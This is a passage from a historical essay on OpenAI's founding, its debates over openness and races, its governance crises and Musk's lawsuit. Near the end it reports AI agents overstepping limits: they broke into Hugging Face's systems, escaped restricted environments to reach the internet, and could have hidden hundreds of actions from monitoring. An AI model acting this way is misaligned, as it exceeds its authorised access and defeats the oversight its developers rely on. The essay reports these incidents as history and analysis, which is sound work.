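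The evidence from evolution is the weaker part of the case, because it doesn't show that engineers would cross the same gap in a month. *What just happened?* (2026), a LessWrong essay by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, harshly criticizes the lab but accepts that takeoff has been much slower than Yudkowsky predicted. The second condition has held up better, since even a takeoff lasting years could move faster than safety research if the developers were racing.

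Alexander also attacked a slightly stronger promise than the one OpenAI had made. He quoted the announcement as saying that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". In the copy in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted for the Future of Life Institute on launch day, the phrase ends "as is possible safely". The word "safely" was a weak safeguard, and Altman had left it out when he told Levy that everyone would get everything. However, Altman and Musk had discussed requiring the board's consent before any dangerous release, which Alexander could not have known.

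He ended by hoping that the founders were smarter than he was and knew something he didn't, or else had made a simple error and could "change their minds". People in the field had told him that several teams were speeding up, so he saw OpenAI as an act of desperation by people who wanted to be Dr. Good and could see no careful way to keep up. He treated the founding as a result of the race and did not ask whether a new laboratory would make the race worse.

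The Future of Life Institute reposted the essay, so it reached people who already worried about AI. Much of the wider public probably did not share that worry. Three days before Alexander's post, Adam Lashinsky opened a Fortune column on OpenAI by asking whether readers were frightened of machines dominating humankind, and answered "Me neither". The history he had studied at college suggested to him that people eventually harness technology. A reader who agreed would have had no reason to want OpenAI stopped or more secretive.

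### Sutskever's reply

Hassabis emailed an objection to Musk on 2 January 2016. *OpenAI Email Archives* prints the message with the sender's name blacked out. Hassabis had seen Musk and Altman praising open-source AI in interviews, and he wrote that open-sourcing was no panacea for safety and might well increase the danger to the world. He linked to Alexander's essay for an explanation of the more obvious reasons, said there were others, and asked for counter-arguments.

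Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever at 8:18 that morning, and Sutskever answered 48 minutes later. He summarised Alexander's two conditions accurately and disputed neither. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer. The "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once somebody had built it, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the short term and possibly the medium term, because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later. The next message in the archive is from mid-February and is about something else.

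Sutskever's answer works if AI arrives gradually. It could easily fail in a hard takeoff, the case he was answering, because the useful ideas would already be public by the time anyone knew to stop publishing. In interviews, Altman and Musk justified openness by saying that spreading AI widely would protect people from a monopoly, but Sutskever wrote privately that openness would attract staff.

Altman's June 2015 plan had already left open which work to share, so the email was not quite a change of policy. The essay seems to have led the founders to spell out a limit they already had in mind.

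### Bostrom on openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) examined the same question at length and more cautiously. He thanked all three founders of DeepMind for comments or discussion, but none of OpenAI's founders. He thought openness was mostly good in the short run because it spread useful tools cheaply. He worried mainly about the last stage before superhuman AI.

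As in the DeepMind founders' plan, safety at that stage depends on a long lead. Openness shortens the lead because everyone has the same methods, so a developer that needs six more months to build and test its controls loses the option of pausing or of accepting a safer but slower system. Having more competitors also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards. Bostrom co-wrote the article on the unilateralist's curse and listed it in his references, but he did not use it to assess the decision to found OpenAI.

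He doubted Altman and Brockman's hope that having many AIs would keep any one of them in check. If different groups build their systems from the same published design, the systems may all share the same flaw. Competition among AIs also would not necessarily protect people. He pointed out that modern humans competed with one another, and this did little to protect the other hominid species that lived alongside them.

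A small model in one of Bostrom's footnotes shows how openness could even defeat the founders' main purpose. In the model, building AI takes a certain number of key ideas, and each researcher finds them at random at some rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding any given idea in the time available, and a group of ten has a 63% chance. If AI needs three ideas and everybody works in secret, the group is about 290 times as likely as the lone researcher to find all three. If two of the ideas are already public, the group is less than seven times as likely to find the last one. Openness therefore shrinks the advantage of a giant like Google, as Musk and Altman wanted. But if powerful hardware is already widely available when only one idea is missing, openness also makes it more likely that some small group will find that idea and gain enormous power,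 the kind of concentration OpenAI's founders had set out to prevent.

Bostrom considered starting open and closing later, which was roughly Sutskever's plan. He objected that if a laboratory can stop sharing AI whenever it likes, its openness "cannot serve as a credible commitment" to keep sharing, so the founders could not keep the option of secrecy and also guarantee the world against monopoly. Bostrom added that starting open has a further drawback if closing later is harder than opening later. Publishing a method gives up option value, because a laboratory can release a secret method later but cannot take it back once others have read it.

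### One laboratory more

The founders could answer both critics by publishing less, but Ben Hoffman's objection was harder to meet. He published *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* on his blog and on LessWrong in April 2017, shortly after OpenAI received the largest grant that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had ever made. The grant was a sign of how far people concerned with AI safety had accepted the laboratory.

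Hoffman argued that if OpenAI and DeepMind were working on problems that mattered for superhuman AI, the new laboratory made a race between them more likely. DeepMind had been far enough ahead to stop and check its work. With a credible rival close behind, each laboratory might be less careful because it feared that the other would be. OpenAI would therefore have made DeepMind more dangerous than it had been. Hoffman thought it more likely that the two laboratories were not working on problems relevant to superhuman AI. In that case, he argued, OpenAI drew money, talent and attention away from people working on how to make such AI safe.

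Hoffman thought publishing made things worse, but his main argument was against adding a competitor, and it would apply even to a completely secret OpenAI. That argument depends on how many competitors already existed. Several commenters told him he had overlooked Facebook, Microsoft, Baidu and Google's other AI group, Google Brain, all of which had started AI research before OpenAI was founded. Hoffman granted that DeepMind might matter less than he had supposed. Another commenter, Andrew Schreiber, thought the race was already under way and that DeepMind had done far more than OpenAI to start it when its program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which caused a sensation in East Asia.

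Suppose each laboratory independently has an 80% chance of being willing to pause at the critical moment. Adding a second laboratory lowers the chance that all of them pause from 80% to 64%, while adding a sixth lowers it only from 33% to 26%. The founding of OpenAI therefore did more harm if DeepMind was alone at the front than if it was one of five or six. If Hoffman is right about fear, the loss is larger in either case, because each laboratory would become less willing to pause as the others caught up.

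Paul Christiano, a safety researcher at OpenAI and a former housemate of Hoffman's, gave the best reply. He agreed that adding a group generally makes coordination harder but thought a well-intentioned one might almost as plausibly make it easier. In the arithmetic above, if the sixth laboratory were certain to pause and its example raised each of the other five's chance of pausing from 80% to 85%, the chance that all of them paused would rise from 33% to 44%. Christiano therefore thought the real disagreement between Hoffman and the founders was over whether OpenAI would be more committed to a good outcome than the other laboratories. He asked Hoffman whether, if he were Musk and expected Google and DeepMind to do something destructive, he would leave it to them and hope for the best.

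The reply is right about where the disagreement lies, but its case for OpenAI depends on the founders' opinion of themselves. Bostrom had remarked in a footnote that most groups will probably think they are exceptionally altruistic and careful, whether or not they are. Christiano's question also leaves out some choices. Instead of starting another laboratory, someone in Musk's position could have funded safety research, pressed for regulation or helped DeepMind leave Google.

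In OpenAI's early years, its staff also argued that if researchers held back while computers grew cheaper, somebody could later scale up an AI very suddenly. They said it might therefore be safer to build AI sooner and let progress use up the available hardware gradually. This answers both Alexander and Hoffman, because it presents faster work as a way to avoid a hard takeoff. *What just happened?* objects that people applied such reasoning to whichever part of AI progress they wanted to speed up, and assumed that some other bottleneck would slow things down later. The argument could be right in principle, but it also suits anyone who wants to build AI.

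### A later defence

Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI employee, partly defended the laboratory in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022), which he did not offer as a full evaluation of its strategy. Altman and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, reviewed a draft. Hilton listed as a misconception the idea that OpenAI was unaware of the danger of a race, and pointed to the promise in its charter to stop competing with a careful project that came close to AGI first, and to start helping it.

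Hilton thought the critics and OpenAI's leaders disagreed mostly about facts. The leaders expected a slower takeoff, had more hope that experiments on capable systems would solve the safety problem, and worried more about malicious users. He expected them to change their minds if they saw clear evidence that they were wrong.

Some readers replied that hardly anyone made the claims he had refuted. Others objected to waiting for evidence, since an AI might behave well through every test and go wrong only once it was powerful. One asked why people who understood races well enough to promise to stop at the end would keep racing until then. A former employee wrote that OpenAI had meaningfully sped up AI and had not taken that downside seriously enough, although safety-minded colleagues had pushed back.

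Hoffman objected that a second laboratory increases the pressure on the first, and this holds even if the people running the second understand the problem perfectly. Hilton showed that OpenAI's leaders had thought about races, but Hoffman had never claimed otherwise. A promise to stop competing late in a race does not undo the effects of the years of competition before it.

### Openness went, the competitor stayed

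In April 2017 the first commenter under Hoffman's essay wrote that everyone close to OpenAI agreed it was open "in name only". He credited this to safety-minded people who had gone to work there. In 2020 OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in a paper but did not release the trained model. The critics of openness had largely got what they asked for, though how much they caused it is doubtful. The founders had planned limits on openness before anyone objected, and secrecy later suited OpenAI because it had products to sell.

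Nobody closed OpenAI, merged it with DeepMind or confined it to safety research because of Hoffman's argument. This was probably in large part because removing the extra competitor would have required the founders to give up what they had set out to do, whereas OpenAI could publish less and still keep its staff, donors and ambition to build AGI.

The change also weakened the case for having founded OpenAI. In public, Altman and Musk had justified a new laboratory mainly by saying that it would give AI to everyone. Once OpenAI began to keep its methods to itself, they could still say that it would share the benefits, but outsiders had to take this on trust. The remaining justification was that OpenAI would be more careful than Google, which also became harder for outsiders to check as the laboratory published less.

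Hardly anyone raised the more basic question of whether a few people may take such a step on behalf of everyone else. Critics could not attack Altman's idea of five rich Americans deciding what was good for the world, because he had proposed it in a private email. But it was plain from the public announcement that a small group had decided the matter among themselves. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had made a related argument in 2008, that AI will affect people so profoundly that its developers in effect represent future humanity and owe it transparency.

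People often take Hibbard's argument as support for open-source AI, but it supports openness about plans at least as strongly. Bostrom drew a similar distinction, seeing long-term dangers in publishing methods and code but generally welcoming openness about a project's goals and about who governs it. OpenAI's founders did nearly the reverse in 2015, when they promised to publish their research but kept their discussions about who would control OpenAI private.

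One commenter raised the unilateralist's curse in the LessWrong discussion of *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. The thread had turned to a machine learning researcher who was more afraid of being murdered by people who feared superhuman AI than of the AI itself, and Hoffman had begged readers not to consider violence. The commenter advised anyone tempted by a drastic act to treat the fact that no one else had done it as a sign that it was a bad idea. He was addressing people who might turn to violence, though the same reasoning applied to the founding of OpenAI.

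### Why so few people objected

The silence puzzled Hoffman. He had discussed OpenAI with many people who worried about AI, and they often tried to make the best case for it, but none would say that they themselves thought OpenAI as first conceived was a good idea. In the comments he added that something was going badly wrong if people publicly promised to do what experts thought harmful and hardly anyone complained. If the people he spoke to were typical, which they may not have been, most of those best able to judge the plan privately thought it was a mistake, but an outsider looking for published objections would have concluded that they mostly approved.

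Comments from 2017 suggest why some people held back from criticizing OpenAI publicly. One reader wrote that Musk was "too high-status" for people to feel comfortable telling him he was wrong, and named OpenAI as an example. Private reassurance may also have mattered, since anyone who heard from a friend at OpenAI that its openness was mostly for show had less reason to attack it in public. Hoffman replied that an institution's incentives mattered much more than hints from insiders.

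People could also rely on a friend's judgement instead of forming their own. A commenter writing as Aceso Under Glass disclosed that she was a friend of Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and had "outsourced" her opinion on AI risk to him since before he worked there. Trusting a well-informed friend is sensible for one person, but when many people trust the same friend, their agreement is little more evidence than his opinion alone.

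The safety community also needed OpenAI's help to be taken seriously by machine learning researchers. Several commenters reported that these researchers often regarded people who feared superhuman AI as cranks. Jeffrey Ladish argued that OpenAI could change this, because researchers would listen to an organisation that made real progress in their field, but not to MIRI or Bostrom's institute. Anyone who agreed had a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, whatever they thought of its founding.

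*What just happened?*, written in 2026, gives a first-hand account of the same motive. While working on it, the writer looked again at a critical post by Adam Shimi and found that he had strongly downvoted it, lowering its score on LessWrong. He thinks he did so because he was "scared of the alignment community alienating OpenAI", and he is horrified by how sycophantic he was. The vote is on record, but his explanation of it is a later reconstruction. Shimi's post also came some years after Hoffman's, when OpenAI was more powerful, so the episode shows that such fear existed but not how common it was in 2015. By 2022 some former staff had a further reason for silence. A commenter under Hilton's post pointed out that they had signed agreements not to disparage the company.

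Yudkowsky has since described his reaction as despair. In a remark reproduced by Quotewise, he recalls that a conference on what to do about the danger of AI led to OpenAI, which he calls "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". He must have made the remark after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, because he mentions ChatGPT. He says the founders feared that a secret elite would get AI, when the real problem was that nobody knew how to build it safely. He recalls realising in 2015 that this was what humanity would choose to do.

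Yudkowsky's complaint is essentially Alexander's, and he may well remember the feeling accurately, but his history is less exact. If he means the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015, OpenAI did not come directly out of it, since Altman had not yet put the idea to Musk. When Hoffman looked for earlier warnings to cite in 2017, he pointed his readers to Alexander and Bostrom, not Yudkowsky.

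## Attempts to check or redirect OpenAI, 2017 to 2026

The people who tried to redirect OpenAI from 2017 onwards had money it needed or votes on its board, and one of them sued it. Its critics in the first two years had no way to make it change. The success of the later attempts is a fair measure of how reversible the founding still was.

### Who would control the AGI

The founders were the first to want to undo part of the founding. By the summer of 2017 they had concluded that AGI would take far more computing power than a charity could buy. Sutskever told Musk in July that OpenAI should go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that it could ultimately build AGI with less than $10 billion in hardware. A tenth of that sum, $1 billion, would have been more than seven times all the donations the non-profit ever received. The same month Musk said that a non-profit had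 been right early on but might not be now, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Brockman sketched a path for OpenAI to become a for-profit company in 2018 and eventually, at a time he marked "when: ??", a government project.

Musk, who was co-chair and the largest donor, wanted between 50% and 60% of the new company's shares, initial control and the role of chief executive. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces an email of 13 September in which he proposed to appoint four board members, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He expected the board to grow quickly to twelve or sixteen members, which would reduce his share of the votes to about a quarter. But under his rules a new member could join only if all but one of the existing members agreed. Any two votes could block an appointment, so with four of the first seven seats Musk could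 have kept his majority for as long as he liked.

In August Sutskever and Brockman had told Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between them and Musk, that they needed an "ironclad" agreement against any one person having absolute control of AGI. Zilis summarized this for Musk, who replied seven minutes later that they should go and start a company. Sutskever and Brockman kept negotiating anyway and came close to accepting his terms.

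On 20 September they sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want that, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. Since all of them feared that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, they argued, it made no sense to create a company in which Musk could become the dictator. They also told Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since his stated reasons kept changing.

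They also blamed themselves. They had kept quiet because they feared losing both men as partners, and because the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had made them careless about control.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough. He told them to either leave or keep OpenAI a non-profit, and said he would pay nothing more until they firmly committed to staying. OpenAI has since written that he withheld funding during the talks and that Reid Hoffman covered the salaries. The prospect of another donor may have made it easier to remain a non-profit. Altman told Zilis that "Holden", presumably Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, was irked by the for-profit plan and might give much more if OpenAI dropped it. Altman mentioned $100 million, but nobody had committed to it.

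Two founders with far less money than Musk kept him from taking control, mainly because they objected before anyone had signed an agreement. DeepMind's founders, by contrast, spent years trying to negotiate their way out of an agreement they had already signed.

### Tesla, and a goodbye

OpenAI still needed money, and in January 2018 its leaders considered an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. Altman reported that members of the safety team had many concerns about where it might lead. Musk refused to support it because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility, and by March OpenAI had abandoned the plan. The safety staff had objected before the plan went ahead and got the result they wanted, though Musk's refusal probably mattered more.

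On 31 January Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". The next day he forwarded an analysis by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left to run Tesla's AI work. Karpathy thought that OpenAI could never raise enough to compete, and that continuing to publish its research might make things worse, because Google could copy every advance and apply it on a larger scale. He suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would be its "cash cow" and fund the research from car sales.

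Someone who accepted Karpathy's diagnosis could also have concluded that OpenAI should stop publishing or close. Closing would still have been fairly easy, because OpenAI had no product or shareholders and Brockman was planning for only about 100 staff by the end of the year. Nobody in the exchange suggested it. Musk wanted OpenAI to have a richer parent, and Brockman wanted 900 people by the end of 2020. In the same email, he wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race.

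Musk could stop giving money, but he couldn't make researchers work at Tesla, and by OpenAI's account they didn't want to. He said goodbye to the staff on 20 February. That December he told OpenAI's leaders that without a dramatic change, its chance of mattering was "0%. Not 1%", and that they should raise billions a year or forget it. Losing their biggest donor pushed them towards investors, since they still wanted to build AGI. Musk's departure also eventually led to another competitor, xAI, which he started in March 2023.

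### A promise to stop competing

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter containing an unusual promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI will work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

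There is no public record of OpenAI invoking the clause. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, and it has a strong interest in answering no. The trigger is also harder to reach than it looks, because it requires more than an even chance over two years, which corresponds to about 29% a year. Even Musk's higher guess about DeepMind in 2016, 50% within two or three years, would not have exceeded that threshold.

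Suppose three laboratories are equally advanced and one of them is certain to build AGI within two years. If success means building AGI first, each has a one in three chance, so none meets the trigger. OpenAI wrote the clause because it feared a close race, but under this definition a laboratory is less likely to qualify when the race is closer and has more competitors. If success means building AGI at all, several laboratories might qualify at the same time, and OpenAI would have to choose which one to help.

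In 2023 OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause, a cap on investors' earnings and governance by the non-profit among the features of its structure meant to give it good incentives. OpenAI removed the cap in 2025 and may be dropping the clause too. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expected "periods" in which OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious problems before going further. That is much weaker than a commitment to stop, and he did not repeat the promise to step aside, an omission Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. The charter was still on OpenAI's website two months later, so OpenAI hasn't formally withdrawn the promise.

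### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI created the for-profit company that its founders had failed to agree on in 2017. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Altman told Musk that all the investors understood they should never expect a profit.

The non-profit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could own a stake in it, and those who did could not vote when the mission and the investors' interests might conflict. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the charter came first, even at the cost of their stake. Altman sent Musk the announcement in advance, and according to OpenAI, Musk asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest in the company.

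These rules protected the directors' judgement from their own financial interests. They did not do the same for the staff, whom OpenAI wanted to attract with shares like those of a start-up. An employee who had agreed to put the charter first would have had a weak case in court if the board made his shares worthless, but he could still resign.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and more than $13 billion by 2024 without getting a seat on the non-profit's board, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*. It did get commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, but under an unusual term of the partnership those rights would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), who traced the wording of that term over the years, wrote that the term appeared to end on 27 April 2026.

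### Five days in November 2023

The non-profit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023. Three of its six members, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked for OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever voted with the three outsiders. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, made Mira Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening.

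On Saturday a senior executive told staff that the dismissal was due to a breakdown in communication, not to wrongdoing or OpenAI's safety practices. Investors pressed the board to take Altman back, and talks began. According to press reports, the directors also asked Dario Amodei whether he would run OpenAI and merge it with Anthropic. He declined. A merger would have removed one competitor from the race, which is roughly what Ben Hoffman had argued for in 2017.

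Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate his return. The talks failed, and that night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Shortly before midnight in California, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft.

By the end of Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Sutskever signed too, and said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

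Late on Tuesday the two sides reached an agreement. Altman returned as chief executive, and a new board took over. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. D'Angelo was the only member of the old board who stayed. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, calls the reversal a staff revolt.

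Hardly anyone disputed the board's legal right to dismiss Altman. The board lost because it could not make the other 770 employees stay, and they had reasons to leave. Many expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Loyalty to Altman and anger at the board's refusal to explain itself also mattered. It is impossible to say how many would have signed the letter threatening to quit if no money had been at stake.

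Microsoft's offer to hire all the staff made their threat to resign believable, because it is much easier for 700 people to leave together if they don't each have to find a new job. Microsoft also had the computers and rights to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have continued much of their work there. DeepMind's founders had no such backing when they planned to leave Google.

In 2017 Musk told Sutskever and Brockman that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because they thought that once a company was on track to AGI, it would be "much more important than any individual". Events in 2023 suggested that both sides were partly right. Sutskever helped remove Altman as chief executive, but most of the company's employees then threatened to leave with Altman.

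### The explanations that came later

The directors said very little that week. Toner gave her account on a podcast in May 2024, saying that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and sometimes lied to it. She said that its members had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that he had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, he told other directors untrue things to try to push her off the board. She and McCauley argued in *The Economist* that month that AI companies cannot reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit.

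In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting his executives against one another. Much of the material came from Murati. Sutskever had been thinking for at least a year about removing Altman.

Altman has admitted that he handled the dispute with Toner badly, and in January 2025 he described the episode as a failure of governance by well-meaning people, including himself. The main evidence in his favor is a review that the new board commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale. According to OpenAI's summary of March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the finances. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI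 published only the summary, and the people who had just put Altman back in charge had chosen the reviewers.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Toner's complaint was that the board existed to provide oversight and could not oversee Altman because it doubted his word. She didn't claim that it had discovered a dangerous system. If her complaint was true, it was a good reason to dismiss him whatever the state of the technology. But the directors were careless in carrying out the dismissal, with no lasting successor lined up and no explanation ready for the staff. Toner has said they kept the plan secret because Altman would have worked to undermine it as soon as he heard. That is plausible, but the secrecy also meant that nobody else had a reason to take their side.

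One director had told OpenAI's executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. The staff quoted the remark in their letter as proof that the board was unfit. The director was right that a charity for humanity might have to do this, and a board that could never say so would have had no real power to stop the company's work. But by 2023 destroying the company would not have stopped the work, because the researchers would have gone on building AGI at Microsoft without a charter or a non-profit above them, leaving the non-profit with a name and some models. The directors who gave way may therefore have made the safer choice, even if they had been right to dismiss Altman.

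The earlier example of a laboratory that serves as its own pilot raised the question of how sure its founders must be that they would be willing to stop. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors were willing to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, but they could not make the removal last. Sutskever, one of those directors, left the following May and soon co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Like Musk, he failed to redirect OpenAI and then helped start a competitor.

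### What the non-profit kept

Investors soon put pressure on the new board. In late 2024 they put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more ordinary company with no cap on profits. In December OpenAI proposed a structure in which the non-profit would own shares but no longer control the business. Former employees and charities objected, and the plan had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control, and both attorneys general agreed to a revised plan that October.

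The for-profit business is now a public benefit corporation, which must consider interests other than its shareholders'. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the stock, and Microsoft holds about 27%, according to Dagens' *OpenAI drops ‘safely’ from mission statement after for-profit restructuring*. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its four-member safety committee can order the company to halt a release, even one the company's own rules permit. OpenAI kept its charter, including the promise to stop competing with and start assisting any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before it does.

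Dagens writes that the non-profit gave up much of its control, while Olson writes that it still controls OpenAI. Both descriptions are fair, because Dagens is describing share ownership and Olson is describing the right to appoint directors. That right is much the same power that failed in 2023. Olson thinks another dramatic dismissal is unlikely because the current directors are pressing the company harder for returns.

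The safety committee's power looks easier to use. Its members can delay one model without asking anyone to give up a job or a leader, so they are less likely to provoke a revolt. However, they have a new reason to hesitate, because a long delay could shrink the Foundation's own fortune. Its stake is worth about $220 billion at the $852 billion valuation that OpenAI reached in 2026. Mint reported that OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024. The change doesn't reduce the committee's power, but it removes wording that a future critic could have cited.

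The two attorneys general got more from OpenAI than Musk or the old board had. They could withhold a consent OpenAI needed to finish the deal, and employees could not nullify that power by resigning. But their job was to protect a charity's assets and purpose, and they had no mandate to ask whether it should be building AGI.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. He claimed that his donations had created a charitable trust, that Altman and Brockman had breached it by building a business and had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them. He asked the court to award $150 billion to a charitable trust, remove Altman and unwind the for-profit structure. The jury heard three weeks of testimony (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

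On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot".

The law allowed three years for a claim of breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 for the charitable trust claim, August 2022 for unjust enrichment and November 2021 for a third claim, apparently the one against Microsoft. Musk argued that he only understood in 2023 what OpenAI had become. OpenAI answered that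 he should have known much earlier. He had read the announcement of the capped-profit company before it was made public.

The court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission, or even whether Musk's donations had created a trust. The jury made no finding about Musk's motives, though OpenAI's lawyer said the verdict confirmed that the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk complained, correctly, that nobody had ruled on the merits.

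Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Judge Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when Musk should have known is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury on the facts. It is unclear whether he has appealed. The appeal widely reported during the summer is in a separate case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

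Time limits like this work badly when an act's importance takes years to become clear. If Musk's three years began with the announcement of March 2019, they ended in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT made OpenAI famous. A donor who wanted to undo the restructuring had to sue while the company was small and the harm mostly hypothetical.

Even a complete victory in court would have come too late to undo the founding. The court could have moved money and shares back to a charity and removed Altman, but the researchers and their methods would still have existed. The staff might also have left rather than work under a court's arrangement, since most of them had threatened to quit when the board fired Altman in November 2023.

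### Pausing without closing

OpenAI slowed itself down in 2026. In July, AI agents that it was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold while the company tested safeguards on smaller ones. OpenAI restarted that run ten days later.

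The company said that the new security standards caused significant expense and delay, and that the extra monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing it covered. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were supposed to pause the activity.

The precautions soon failed. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports.

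Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. Shelving the model preserves option value, since OpenAI can still release it later.

These decisions succeeded where the board of 2023 failed partly because they required so little of anyone. Employees kept their jobs and shares, investors kept their company, and everyone expected training to start again. OpenAI's leaders ordered the pauses themselves and decided when the problem was fixed. Outsiders had some view of the result. On 22 October the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research described several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.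 OpenAI told the evaluators it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A pause of a few weeks over faults that engineers can patch is a mild test, and nobody yet knows what OpenAI would do about a fault it could not repair while its competitors carried on.

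Altman seems to want help with that case. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, reports his view that the industry should put egos and competition aside to deal with safety, and his hint that a coordinated plan might come soon. On 30 November he and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though they also wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI. In 2015 Altman had been almost sure that nobody could stop AI. Limiting its capabilities would require every leading developer to agree, and there are more of them now than there were then, partly because of OpenAI, which he went on to found.

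## Anthropic, 2021: a third laboratory founded by critics of the second

The number of developers grew again when some of OpenAI's staff left and started Anthropic early in 2021. OpenAI had announced on 29 December 2020 that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving, and that he and a handful of colleagues planned a new project that would probably involve less product development and more research. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* names seven co-founders: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah.

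### The people who had made OpenAI fast

Several of the seven had done more than almost anyone to speed up OpenAI. Dario Amodei was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early attempt to turn worries about AI into ordinary research. He then pushed OpenAI from its first small language model to GPT-2 and GPT-3, and led the effort to scale GPT-3's training to 10,000 graphics processors, according to *What just happened?*, an account by a former employee. Brown was first author of the GPT-3 paper. Amodei, Brown, Kaplan and McCandlish also worked on the "scaling laws" paper of January 2020. It showed that language models improve predictably as developers increase their size, data and computing power, so anyone with enough money could use it as a guide to building better models.

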